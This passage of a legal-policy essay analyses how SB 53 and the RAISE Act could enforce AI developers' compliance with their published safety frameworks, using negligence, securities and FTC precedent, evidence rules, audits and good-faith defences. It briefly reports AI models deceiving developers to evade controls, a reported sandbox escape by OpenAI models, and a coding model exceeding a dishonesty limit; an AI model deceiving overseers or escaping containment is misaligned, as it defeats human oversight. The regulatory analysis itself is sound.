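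Inspectors would not catch everything either. Enbridge's control room ignored the company's clear ten-minute limit even though a regulator had the power to inspect the company. Coglianese and Lazer cited a 2002 federal report that found inspectors at meat plants often lacked the expertise to judge the companies' safety plans. An agency that inspected AI developers would have to recruit from a small group of experts whom the developers also want to hire.

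Record-keeping would be the cheapest feature for California to add. The legislature could require developers to document each promised test as they run it, and to record and justify any departure from the framework. The state would not need a new inspectorate, since the attorney general could request the records when there was reason to suspect a breach. New York's new office might impose a similar requirement first, by rule, and Illinois's auditors will need similar records whether or not the state requires developers to keep them.

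## Company policies in negligence, securities and consumer cases

Federal rules require pipeline operators to follow their own procedures. Most companies face no such requirement, but their internal policies still end up in court, often after an accident or a fall in the share price. Breaking the policy isn't itself illegal in these cases, so the person suing uses the policy as evidence of something else, such as carelessness or deception, which can be hard to prove.

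### Safety rules after an accident

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and somebody gets hurt as a result. "Reasonable care" is vague, so injured people often point to the company's own safety rules to show what it should have done.

In January 1962, Los Angeles police officer Abraham Weber was driving to a suspected bank robbery with his siren on when he collided with Arthur Dillenbeck's car. Dillenbeck died two days later. Witnesses testified that Dillenbeck had a green light and that Weber was driving at 40 to 60 miles an hour, though Weber put his speed at 30. The police department advised officers in its training bulletins to slow to about 15 when crossing a blind intersection against the signal. The trial judge kept the bulletins from the jury, which found for the city.

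In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the California Supreme Court reversed that judgment. Justice Tobriner reasoned that an employer's safety rule reflects an informed judgment that a precaution is practical, which helps a jury decide what reasonable care required. A jury may also treat an employee's failure to follow the rule as a sign of carelessness, he wrote, whatever the rule is about. When the city objected that the bulletins were only discretionary guidelines, Tobriner answered that discretion didn't matter if they were specific enough to show how the department balanced safety against speed. A rule telling officers to be careful would have been useless, because it would only repeat the legal standard. Two dissenting justices thought the bulletins were lectures rather than rules.

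Even in California, though, a safety rule is only evidence in a negligence case. Tobriner said the city could tell the jury that it had written a rule out of excessive caution, and gave the example of a bulletin advising officers to assume that all other motorists were partially deaf. A developer sued under SB 53 could not make that argument. If it promised an outside biosecurity test and skipped the test, it would have broken a binding promise even if a careful company would not have needed the test.

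New York's courts are less willing to use a company's rules against it. Estelle Gilson was at the Metropolitan Opera in December 2001 when Donald Taitt, who had Parkinson's disease, returned from the intermission after the lights had gone down. Gilson stepped into the aisle to let him pass, and he lost his balance and knocked her down four steps. The Met's guidelines called for staff with flashlights to escort people to their seats when the lights were low, but nobody had escorted Taitt.

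In *Gilson v Metropolitan Opera* (2005), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, ruled for the Met. Judge Ciparick held that the Met had no legal duty to escort Taitt and that its guidelines could not be a basis for liability, because they "go beyond the standard of ordinary care". The one dissenter would have had a jury decide whether it was reasonable to let an infirm man walk in unaided in the dark.

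Lower courts in New York apply this rule strictly. In *Asantewaa v City of New York*, the Appellate Division held that an ambulance passenger could not base a claim on the fire department's seat-belt rule, because the law did not require the crew to make sure adult passengers had fastened their belts. New York Appellate Digest's *Allowing in Evidence Internal Rules Which Imposed a Higher Standard of Care* describes a case, apparently about a subway train, in which an appeals court ordered a new trial because the jury had seen internal rules stricter than the law.

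Suppose a developer skips the outside biosecurity test it promised, and criminals then use the model to make a pathogen. If the victims sue in California, they can probably show the jury the promise. In New York, a judge would first have to decide whether ordinary care already required such a test, which is difficult in an industry this young. The victims would have a stronger case if most other developers ran such tests, because courts often treat industry custom as evidence of reasonable care. The New York Appellate Division's opinion in *Gilson v Metropolitan Opera* left open a possible exception for an injured person who had relied on the defendant's internal rule, but few victims of a pandemic will have relied on an AI company's safety framework.

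Negligence requires an injury, so there is no negligence case in either state if the skipped test harms nobody, but a developer can breach the adherence duty without injuring anyone.

### Whether this discourages good rules

Courts generally don't let an injured person prove negligence by showing that the defendant made repairs after the accident, because owners might then put off repairs. Tobriner declined to extend this protection to safety rules. Rules prevent accidents, he reasoned, so an employer that adopts them will almost certainly reduce its total liability, even if it sometimes has to explain a rule to a jury. Because a broken rule is only evidence of negligence, the employer can still argue that the rule went too far or did not fit the situation.

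This reply is less convincing for frontier AI. A police department has car accidents every year and can expect better rules to save it money. An AI catastrophe may never happen, and if it does, it may be impossible to trace to one skipped test, so promising the test does little to reduce a developer's expected liability. The developer can also get the safety benefit by running the test under an internal policy that it leaves out of its framework. If it does promise the test, it can't count on persuading a jury that the rule required too much, because under SB 53 breaking a commitment is itself the violation.

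Under New York negligence law, a company can ask more of its staff than the law does without adding to its liability. An opera house, for example, is not bound by an internal rule on flashlights that goes beyond ordinary care. By contrast, from January 2027 the RAISE Act will bind large developers in New York to the promises in their frameworks, even those that go beyond ordinary care.

### Codes of conduct and investors

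Investors who sue a company for fraud must show that it made a false or misleading statement that a reasonable investor would have considered important. They must also show that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money as a result. Many have tried to base such suits on codes of conduct, arguing that by publishing a code, a company implies that its people follow it.

Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in August 2010 after the company found that he had broken its code of conduct, partly through inaccurate expense reports. The share price fell, and shareholders sued. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), the federal appeals court for the western states ruled against them. It reasoned that a code of conduct expresses aspirations about how people should behave and does not imply that everyone always does. It also thought that the code gave investors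 little information because federal rules in effect require public companies to have one.

The health insurer Cigna won a similar case. Between April 2014 and December 2015, the federal Medicare agency sent it more than 75 notices about failures to comply with the agency's rules, and in January 2016 the agency barred it from enrolling new Medicare customers. Investors sued over statements in Cigna's code of ethics and its 2013 and 2014 annual reports. In both reports, Cigna said it expected to keep devoting significant resources to compliance, and in the 2013 report it also said it had "established policies and procedures to comply with applicable requirements". In *Singh v. Cigna Corp* (2019), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, called the code "a textbook example of 'puffery'", meaning talk too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. Judge Cabranes thought the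 annual reports were no better as evidence, because Cigna had surrounded its claims with warnings about how complicated the rules were.

Cabranes contrasted Cigna with Jinkosolar, a Chinese solar panel maker. Jinkosolar told investors that it had installed pollution equipment and kept environmental teams on duty 24 hours a day at its factories. The same court had earlier let investors sue over that description because it gave them a detailed and confident picture of how the company controlled its waste.

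Courts do not always dismiss claims based on a code of conduct, however. After the Cigna decision, the jewelry company Signet asked a federal judge to reject claims about its code, which covered protections against harassment. She refused, holding that Cigna had not changed the law on which statements matter to investors, according to *Statements About Corporate Legal and Regulatory Compliance Can Constitute Securities Fraud* by Pomerantz, a law firm that represents investors. Signet later settled the suit, which also involved claims about its customer loans, for $240 million, according to the lawyers Lightdale, Shapiro and Nguyen.

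### The SolarWinds security statement

SolarWinds sells software that businesses and government agencies use to manage their computer networks. Hackers hid malicious code in one of its products, and the company disclosed the attack in December 2020. The SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023.

In July 2024, Judge Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds but allowed claims about a "Security Statement" on the company's website to proceed, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds* (2024). SolarWinds wrote in the statement that it had strong password protections and good control over who could access its systems. The SEC alleged that many of the company's passwords were weak, including "solarwinds123", and that far too many employees had administrator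 privileges.

SolarWinds had also praised its security in other public statements. Engelmayer dismissed the fraud claims about those because the statements were too general to mislead investors, as McDermott Will & Emery's *SEC Faces Headwinds in SolarWinds Cybersecurity Litigation* explains. SolarWinds still had to defend the document that made statements readers could check, although the alleged security failures were the same for both.

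The SEC never had to prove its allegations, which a judge assumes to be true at that stage. The parties told the court in July 2025 that they had a settlement in principle, but the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025) reports that it never materialized. The SEC permanently dropped the remaining claims in November. The agency attributed this to "the exercise of its discretion" in *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) and said that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. The dismissal did not overturn Engelmayer's ruling, which remains a useful example of how a judge separates a checkable claim from a boast, but other courts don't have to follow it because he is a trial judge.

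### Directors who never ask

Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to supervise it. Under *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware case that governs the boards of many large American companies, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law, and must not ignore the warnings it produces. These suits are very hard to win, but in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after listeria in its products killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and no regular way of hearing about food safety. SB 53 makes a similar claim against an AI company's directors more plausible, because departing from the framework is now a breach of law that a board should want to know about. One skipped test would not be enough to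 support a claim, but directors who never arranged to hear whether the company followed its framework would have a weak defense.

### Broken promises to customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can sue businesses for deceptive practices. Under its longstanding test, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

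The dating service OkCupid told users in its privacy policy that it would share their personal information only with certain groups, such as service providers and business partners, unless it informed them and let them opt out. In September 2014, an AI company that OkCupid's founders had invested in asked for a large set of users' photos. The company did not belong to any of the groups listed in the policy. According to the FTC, OkCupid gave it access to nearly three million photos, along with location data, and placed no formal restrictions on how it could use them.

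The FTC sued OkCupid and its affiliate in March 2026, alleging that OkCupid had told users one thing and done another. ArentFox Schiff's *FTC’s OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints* notes that the complaint had a single count, for deception, and did not accuse OkCupid of unfair data practices in general. OkCupid and its affiliate agreed to settle without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the FTC's *Joint Motion to Enter Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*. The proposed order would forbid them to misrepresent their privacy practices and require them to keep records, but they would pay no money.

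Under this approach, a promise in a published policy is a claim about how the company behaves for as long as the policy stays up. OkCupid's policy might have been accurate when written and become false when the company shared the photos. Similarly, California's attorney general could argue under SB 53's false-statement duty that a developer misleads the public if it departs from its framework while still publishing it. The state might also use its Unfair Competition Law, a general statute on unlawful and deceptive business practices.

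The FTC also pursues companies over promises that an investor might have dismissed as puffery. Illuminate, an education technology company, suffered a data breach that affected 10 million students. According to Mondaq's *FTC's Proposed Consent Order With Illuminate Education*, the counts against it included deceiving customers about whether its security was reasonable and whether it would notify them of breaches promptly. The National Law Review's *When “We Take Security Seriously” Isn’t Enough* (2026) reports that the FTC gave final approval to a modified order in June 2026. Because Illuminate settled, no judge had to decide whether its promises were specific enough.

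A consumer case over an AI safety framework would be harder because the framework's promises may not matter to customers. Someone choosing a chatbot to fix spreadsheets may not care whether outside experts tested it for help with bioweapons, whereas a dating service's customers probably care who will see their photos. The people most at risk from a skipped test may not even be customers. The FTC usually presumes that a company's express claims matter to consumers, but the developer could try to show that its claim about testing didn't.

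### Can a developer call its framework aspirational?

Companies get into legal trouble mostly over their precise statements. The law firm ArentFox Schiff advises businesses to avoid phrases such as "we never" and "we always" in privacy policies unless they are sure the statements are true and will stay true until the next update. A developer that followed this advice in its AI safety framework would make fewer firm commitments, but the ones it made would be more reliable.

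Hewlett-Packard's defense would not work for a framework as a whole. It succeeded because the court was asking what investors would infer from a code of conduct. Under the adherence duty, a court would ask whether the developer did what it committed to do, regardless of whether anyone read or believed the commitment. The Hewlett-Packard court's point that companies are practically obliged to have a code doesn't help a developer either, because SB 53 requires developers both to publish a framework and to comply with it. Federal rules push companies to adopt and disclose codes of ethics, but do not generally make it a federal violation for a company to break its own code.

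A developer could still use the defense for individual sentences, such as a statement that it "aspires to" commission outside tests. Cigna benefited from general warnings about complicated regulations because they affected how much an investor would rely on its claims. To be excused from running a test it had promised, however, a developer would have to attach the caveat to that promise, because a general warning in the framework that the science is immature would not be enough.

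Puffery remains a possible defense to the false-statement duty, which covers only "materially" false or misleading statements. "We take catastrophic risk seriously" is probably too vague to be materially false. But SB 53 may change how a court views a developer's specific commitments. Readers of a statutory framework know that the law requires the developer to follow it, so it is more reasonable for them to assume that the developer does. Readers of Hewlett-Packard's code had no particular reason to think that everyone obeyed it.

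The adherence duty makes the most difference when a developer openly breaks a clear commitment and nobody gets hurt. For example, xAI released a coding model that exceeded the company's published limit on dishonesty. xAI disclosed the result in the model card, so anyone who read the card would struggle to claim that the company had hidden it, and a negligence suit would have needed an injury. If the adherence duty had applied at the time, California would not have had to prove deception or harm.

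## How a departure from the framework could be proved

xAI published both its limit on dishonesty and its coding model's score, so anyone could compare the two. Few departures would be so visible. If a developer skips a test and doesn't mention it, outsiders may have no reason to suspect anything, and the state would have to work out what happened from the company's own records.

### The elements of a claim

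Suppose a framework promises that an outside laboratory will test any model that reaches the company's biological threshold before its release, unless the laboratory has tested an equivalent model in the past six months. To prove a breach, the state would have to establish that:

- the promise was in the framework on the day of the release;
- the model had reached the threshold;
- the promise required a laboratory to test the model itself, not just to review the company's results;
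- no outside laboratory did so before the release;
- the exception for equivalent models did not apply.

The developer can win by defeating any one element of the claim. Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act specifies who has to prove a violation or how convincing the proof must be, so the ordinary rules for civil cases probably apply. California's Evidence Code generally makes each side prove the facts that its claim or defense depends on, usually by a preponderance of the evidence, which means that a fact is more likely true than not. New York and Illinois courts use the same standard in most civil cases. The attorney general would therefore have the burden of proof, but a much lighter one than a criminal prosecutor has.

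The whistleblower provisions of California's SB 53 weaken an argument a developer might make, that a penalty of up to $1 million calls for "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard that courts apply to some civil claims. Under those provisions, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an employee has to show by a preponderance of the evidence that reporting a problem contributed to the company's retaliation. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Legislators could have set a higher standard for penalties in the same act if they had wanted one.

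It is less clear who has to prove whether an exception applies. Courts usually put that burden on the party that claims an exemption from a statute, and that makes sense for a framework too, because the developer wrote the exception and has the records. But a judge could treat the exception as part of the promise, and then the state would have to show that the exception didn't apply.

It is hard to prove that something did not happen, whatever the standard of proof. The Evidence Code helps a little by directing courts to distrust weak evidence from a party that could have produced stronger evidence. If a developer says it ran a test but offers only an executive's recollection, a judge may wonder why there is no test report.

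### What developers publish

An investigator would probably start with the system card. It is the developer's own account of its testing, so the developer can hardly object when the state quotes it. If the developer promised twelve tests in its framework and described only eleven in the card, the investigator can ask about the twelfth. The omission doesn't prove that the developer departed from the framework, because the law requires only summaries and the developer may have run the test without describing it.

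An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish more. According to the July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they would have had to publish the results of their risk assessments, not just summaries. They would also have had to disclose how much access outside testers had before release, disclose any limits on what those testers could tell the public, and explain why they released any model that would pose a catastrophic risk. On outside testing, the final act requires developers to disclose only "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

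The unredacted copies that developers must keep could show the attorney general a threshold or a test result that the public cannot see. But those copies contain only what the developer chose to write, not the test data behind it. A version of the RAISE Act introduced in the New York State Assembly in March 2025 would have required developers to retain detailed testing records, but the final act does not.

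### What officials receive in confidence

System cards cover models a company releases. For models it uses only in-house, the main evidence is the summary of risk assessments that large developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. If a developer promises in its framework to assess risks each quarter and the office receives nothing for half a year, officials have good reason to suspect a breach. But a summary can leave out awkward details, and the act doesn't give the office power to inspect the assessment behind it.

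The summaries may not reach the people who could sue, either. SB 53 lets the office pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to other agencies, but that provision does not mention summaries of internal-use assessments. Under another provision, only staff with "a specific need to know" can access the summaries. The attorney general could argue that his investigators have such a need, or demand the assessments from the developer. New York's RAISE Act is clearer. As the New York State Senate published it, the act lets the new state office share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other agencies, and requires it to consider sending them to the attorney general.

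Developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Most kinds of incident count only if they cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fell outside the reporting duty. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, but another company might not have.

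An incident report is also weak evidence of whether the developer followed its framework. A model can cause harm even if its developer ran every promised test, and the absence of an incident doesn't show that any of the tests were run. Investigators can best use the report to identify which model and which weeks to examine.

### Employees, evaluators and subpoenas

An employee may be the only person willing to reveal that a test never took place. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a suspected violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people in the company. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the act, which requires it to follow its own framework, so they don't have to show that anyone was in danger. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower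 law.

Large developers must also let these staff report problems anonymously inside the company. Management must update whoever made the report each month on its investigation, and directors and officers normally receive the reports every quarter. If an engineer reports a skipped test in March and the company releases another untested model in July, those quarterly reports would make it hard for the directors to claim that nobody had told them about the skipped test.

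Outside evaluators are the best witnesses to whether a developer kept a promise of outside testing. An evaluator knows whether the developer hired it, when it received the model and whether it finished before the release, but it may not know whether the developer followed the rest of the framework. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, describes such work as a complement to internal testing in "appropriate contexts", a much narrower role than checking a whole framework. Evaluators also have less protection than the July version of SB 53 would have given them. That version barred developers from using contracts to stop outside risk assessors from going to the attorney general, but legislators later removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions.

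The attorney general can use a subpoena to obtain records that none of these people may have seen, such as test logs, launch approvals and emails. He tried to do this with OpenAI in September. A subpoena is the most powerful way to gather evidence, but he needs a reason to investigate and the records have to exist. Some developers promise to create them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes OpenAI's commitment, in its voluntary Preparedness Framework, to document reports to its Safety Advisory Group and the group's "decision and reasoning". If a developer made that promise in its statutory framework, a missing document would itself be a breach.

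### Privilege, and tests that the developer designs

A company can ask its lawyers to review whether it follows its framework, and attorney-client privilege will usually keep their advice secret. The privilege covers communications with lawyers, not the underlying facts. Suppose a lawyer writes to the chief executive that the cybersecurity team skipped its June test. The state probably can't obtain that memo, but it can ask the head of the team under oath whether the test took place. An ordinary test report does not become privileged because somebody copied a lawyer on it. Privilege is therefore a bigger obstacle to proving what executives knew than to proving what the company did.

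Proving that a model has reached a threshold is harder, because the developer usually chooses the test. After xAI's coding model exceeded the company's 50% limit on dishonesty, a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49% on the same benchmark, according to Gallagher. The result may be honest, but outsiders cannot tell whether xAI adjusted the model or the test to get under the limit.

The state could hire experts to run a tougher test, provided the developer had kept the right version of the model. The framework's wording would determine whether the result mattered. If the developer promised safeguards for any model that *has* a dangerous ability, a tougher test could show that the promise applied. If it promised safeguards when *its evaluations show* the ability, the promise would never have applied if the developer honestly ran a weak test that missed the ability. The state would then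 have to look for another commitment, such as one to use tests good enough to detect the ability.

### The Gemini 3 Deep Think dispute

On February 12, 2026, six weeks after SB 53 took effect, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini models spend more computation on hard questions. Critics asked whether Google had kept its promise to run new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Some parts of that question are much easier to answer from public evidence than others.

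The performance increase is well documented. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reported a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* states that the 84.6% score came from the ARC Prize website and that Google itself computed Deep Think's results on another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam. The state would therefore have an outside organization's figure for the most striking result.

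Google could make the increase look smaller by comparing the new score with that of an earlier Deep Think preview, which scored 45.1% at about 100 times the cost of Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*. The new score was still nearly double that. Compared with Gemini 3 Pro, scores rose only from 81.0% to 81.5% on one test of visual understanding, but from 14.3% to 81.5% on problems from the 2025 International Math Olympiad. A court would probably find the increase material.

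Google's answers changed over the following days. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google had published those in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google later corrected its position, saying it did not think the framework required new tests but had run some anyway and would share them shortly.

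A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the new Deep Think turned out to be built on that model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* now labels the 84.6% score "Gemini 3.1 Deep Think Feb 2026". The spokesperson's first answer therefore seems to have been wrong.

That correction also weakens the best defense of the release. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that users could already get more out of existing models by spending more on computation, so Deep Think might not add much danger. Mowshowitz replied that making such performance easy to use is itself a substantial change. Both assumed that Deep Think was the old model with more computation. Google's promise, as Gallagher quotes it, also concerns performance in general, not only dangerous abilities.

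The state would have much more trouble proving that Google left out a required evaluation. Google published no safety results with the update, but the words Gallagher quotes commit it to evaluate, not to publish. A few internal records would settle most of the dispute:

- the identifier of the exact model that users reached through Deep Think on February 12;
- dated logs of the further evaluations, showing which model Google tested and whether Deep Think was switched on;
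- any memo about whether the increase in performance was material;
- the launch approval and the test results attached to it;
- the messages behind the spokesperson's first answer.

Google kept this promise if the logs show that it tested the new Deep Think for each risk in its framework before February 12, even if it explained itself poorly, and broke it if the tests began on February 13. The case would be hardest if Google had tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in time, but only with Deep Think switched off. Mowshowitz reports that Google later found Deep Think no more dangerous than the ordinary model after accounting for the extra cost. This suggests that Google assessed the mode at some point, but doesn't show when.

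California might do better to charge Google with late disclosure. SB 53 requires a transparency report no later than the release of a new or substantially modified model. If the updated Deep Think counts as such a model and Google published the required summaries a week late, the state could prove a violation from the dates alone. Google could reply that Deep Think is a way of running a model and not a model, but it had published a separate *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* for an earlier version, which weakens that argument. For a charge under the adherence duty, the state would also have to show that the Frontier Safety Framework was the document Google had designated under SB 53.

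### What outside monitors have found

Monitors outside the companies mostly compare one published document with another. The Midas Project found the Deep Think discrepancy this way and has raised similar complaints about OpenAI and xAI. The method works when a company has published evidence of its own departure. It can't show how often developers break their commitments, because the cases are not a random sample and a developer that discloses nothing is unlikely to be among them. Gallagher notes that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outside assessments of compliance were still limited.

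A larger study, Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026), concerns the first element of a claim, the text in force. Zhu collected 43 versions of safety frameworks from twelve developers and traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn about it. Developers failed to disclose 64% of the changes when the account had to reveal what changed and in which direction, and 30% when it only had to mention the general type of commitment.

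Zhu found that three-quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. On the strict test, developers left 70% of weakenings undisclosed, compared with 52% of strengthenings. These figures deserve some caution because an AI model did the first round of classification and, although Zhu individually reviewed 244 of the 710 results, no second person classified them independently. The undisclosed changes also don't necessarily violate SB 53, which requires a developer to publish the new text and a justification, but not a list of changes.

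Zhu's other findings matter more for a lawsuit. Developers replaced nine files with altered text at the same web address or under the same version label, so two people could hold different documents with the same name. The changelog for Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, its designated document under SB 53, describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, and Anthropic has removed the three earlier texts from its portal. Someone who suspects that Anthropic broke the framework in February can read what Anthropic says it changed, but can't check the February wording without a saved copy. The attorney general could demand the old text from Anthropic, but without it an outsider might never be able to send him a useful complaint.

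Anthropic handles its voluntary policy better, publishing a marked-up comparison with every revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2. Zhu checked the comparison between versions 3.0 and 3.1 and found that it showed all five material changes. A developer could do the same for its statutory framework with almost no extra work.

Zhu measured whether developers disclosed revisions to their frameworks, not whether they followed the frameworks. An earlier assessment, which Zhu describes as the most thorough to date, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, but it also graded the documents rather than the companies' conduct. To measure adherence, researchers would need records that developers don't publish.

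### Audits and other ways to verify compliance

California nearly gave auditors access to such records. After the governor's working group recommended third-party assessments, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding annual compliance audits to the bill in July 2025. The bill no longer included the audits by the committee's next hearing on it, on September 11. The committee said the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns". Other changes since July dropped whistleblower protection for contractors and made assessments of internal use confidential. Each of these changes removed a way for people outside the company to learn about a breach.

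Americans for Responsible Innovation concluded that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. New York is in a similar position. Its final act omits the audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois, by contrast, has annual audits.

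An audit could help most with breaches that nobody suspects. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a paper from GovAI, proposes that an independent party assess whether a company follows its framework, and argues that this would both increase compliance and reassure outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that even the best current outside assessments lack features standard in more established industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. It recommends examining the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions, and proposes a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much a particular audit can establish.

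In the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They see the law as a way to produce evidence for later policies, since acting too early could entrench bad rules and waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. More detailed frameworks would also make verification easier. For example, an auditor could check whether a developer ran twelve named tests much more easily than whether it did appropriate testing.

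One objection to this program is that too few people could carry it out. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation argues for independent checks but concedes that no private market for them exists yet. The Carnegie report's list of contributors suggests that the pool of experts is small, as people who worked on the report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services. Auditors would also need access to sensitive material, including security plans and tests of weapons-related abilities, and each person with access is another possible source of a leak. An auditor paid by the developer may also be reluctant to report a serious breach.

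Gallagher's objection that auditing a weak framework achieves little is correct about vague clauses, but weaker against firm commitments and process duties. An auditor can find important problems without judging how dangerous the model is, for example that the developer has reports for only eleven of its twelve promised tests, or that three of the reports are dated after the release. This takes access to the files and some persistence, but not many AI experts, who are scarce.

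New York could also make the first element of a claim, what the framework said on the day of a release, easy to prove without audits. The RAISE Act lets the state's new office consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. If the office required them to send each new version on the day it took effect, the state would have a dated copy of every version.

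## Good faith, reasonableness and fair notice as defences

Suppose the state can prove that a developer skipped one of the twelve tests it had promised, then told the public it had run them all. The developer may argue that it made an honest mistake. SB 53 sometimes excuses an honest misstatement, but it has no similar excuse for skipping the test. The developer would need a defense from outside the act for that, and most of those defenses are weak when a company has broken a rule it wrote itself.

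### The exemption for honest and reasonable statements

California's ban on false statements does not cover a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The developer needs both good faith, which depends on what it believed, and reasonableness, which depends on whether it had sensible grounds for that belief.

Suppose an executive writes in a system card that all twelve tests are complete. If she believes this only because her staff usually finish on time, she is sincere but probably not reasonable, since she could have asked them. More rarely, the records might show twelve finished tests while she is convinced, on a hunch that turns out to be right, that one record is fake. The records give her reasonable grounds for the statement, but she did not make it in good faith.

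The past tense in "was made" suggests that a court should judge a statement by what the developer knew, or could have found out, when it made the statement. The outcome is less clear if the developer discovers an error a month later and leaves the system card online. The state could argue that the developer keeps repeating the statement while the card stays online, much as the FTC treats a privacy policy. A developer that corrected the card promptly would avoid this argument.

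The words "This subdivision" limit the exemption to subdivision (e), so it does not apply to the duty in subdivision (a) to adhere to the framework. In subdivision (f), on redactions, the legislators wrote "this section" when they meant all of section 22757.12, so a court could not easily treat "subdivision" as a drafting error.

For the same reason, the exemption does not limit other laws. The California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims in a November lawsuit, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI could not use the exemption against any claims the state brings under laws other than SB 53. Its sincerity might still be relevant to those claims, but only if those laws take it into account.

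New York's RAISE Act has the same exemption in almost the same words. The New York State Senate text places it in subdivision 4 of section 1421, beside the ban on false statements, while the adherence duty is in subdivision 1. New York's legislators had California's finished law in front of them and could have extended the exemption to departures from a framework. They didn't, but this is only mild evidence of what they wanted, because the amendments brought the act closer to California's law in general, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

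### What the legislators traded for it

Legislators added the exemption near the end of SB 53's passage. The July 2025 version, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, banned false statements, including those about compliance, with no exception for honest mistakes. Honesty affected only the penalty, which was at most $10,000 for an unknowing violation that put nobody in danger.

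By September 5, the legislators had added the exemption and dropped that lower limit. The committee heard the revised bill on September 11, allowing each side two witnesses with two minutes each, according to the CalMatters transcript. The Senate gave final approval two days later, by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan.

These changes affected honest mistakes differently depending on the duty. They removed the small penalty for a false statement that was reasonable. For a developer that unknowingly departed from its framework, they removed the $10,000 limit on the penalty and added no exemption, although a judge can still set a low penalty for a minor violation.

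The bill's opponents seem to have understood that the exemption did not cover every violation. According to the committee's September analysis, three trade groups complained in a letter that the September 5 version, which already had the exemption, risked "punishing good-faith developers for technical mistakes".

### Who has to prove good faith

Neither state's act specifies whether the developer must prove that its statement was honest and reasonable, or the state must prove that it wasn't. The usual rule for exemptions would put the burden on the developer. The layout of California's subdivision (e) supports that approach, because the ban is stated in full, and the exemption then appears in a separate paragraph.

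The developer's best argument that the state has the burden of proof comes from the committee's September analysis, where the committee wrote that the bill clarifies what a materially false or misleading statement "does not include". On that reading, bad faith or unreasonableness would be part of what makes a statement illegal, and the state would have to prove it along with everything else. But the committee also described the change as "exempting" certain statements, and the enacted words, "does not apply", fit that description better. The developer will therefore probably have the burden, though no court appears to have decided the question.

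In most cases both sides will offer evidence and the burden of proof won't matter, but it does matter when evidence is missing. If the executive who wrote the system card has left the company and nobody remembers why she thought the twelfth test was finished, a developer with the burden of proof would lose the exemption. That developer therefore has a good reason to record the basis for each claim in a system card before publishing the card.

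### Four combinations of conduct and speech

A developer can follow its framework or depart from it, and can be honest or dishonest about which it did. The table applies the two duties to the framework that promises twelve tests, on the assumption that skipping a test breaches the adherence duty whatever the developer knew. This is the most natural reading of "comply with".

| What the developer did | Its statements were honest and reasonable | Its statements were dishonest or unreasonable |
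|---|---|---|
| Ran all twelve tests | It reports the tests and their results accurately. **Breaches neither duty.** | It describes an alarming result as reassuring. **Breaches the false-statement duty only.** |
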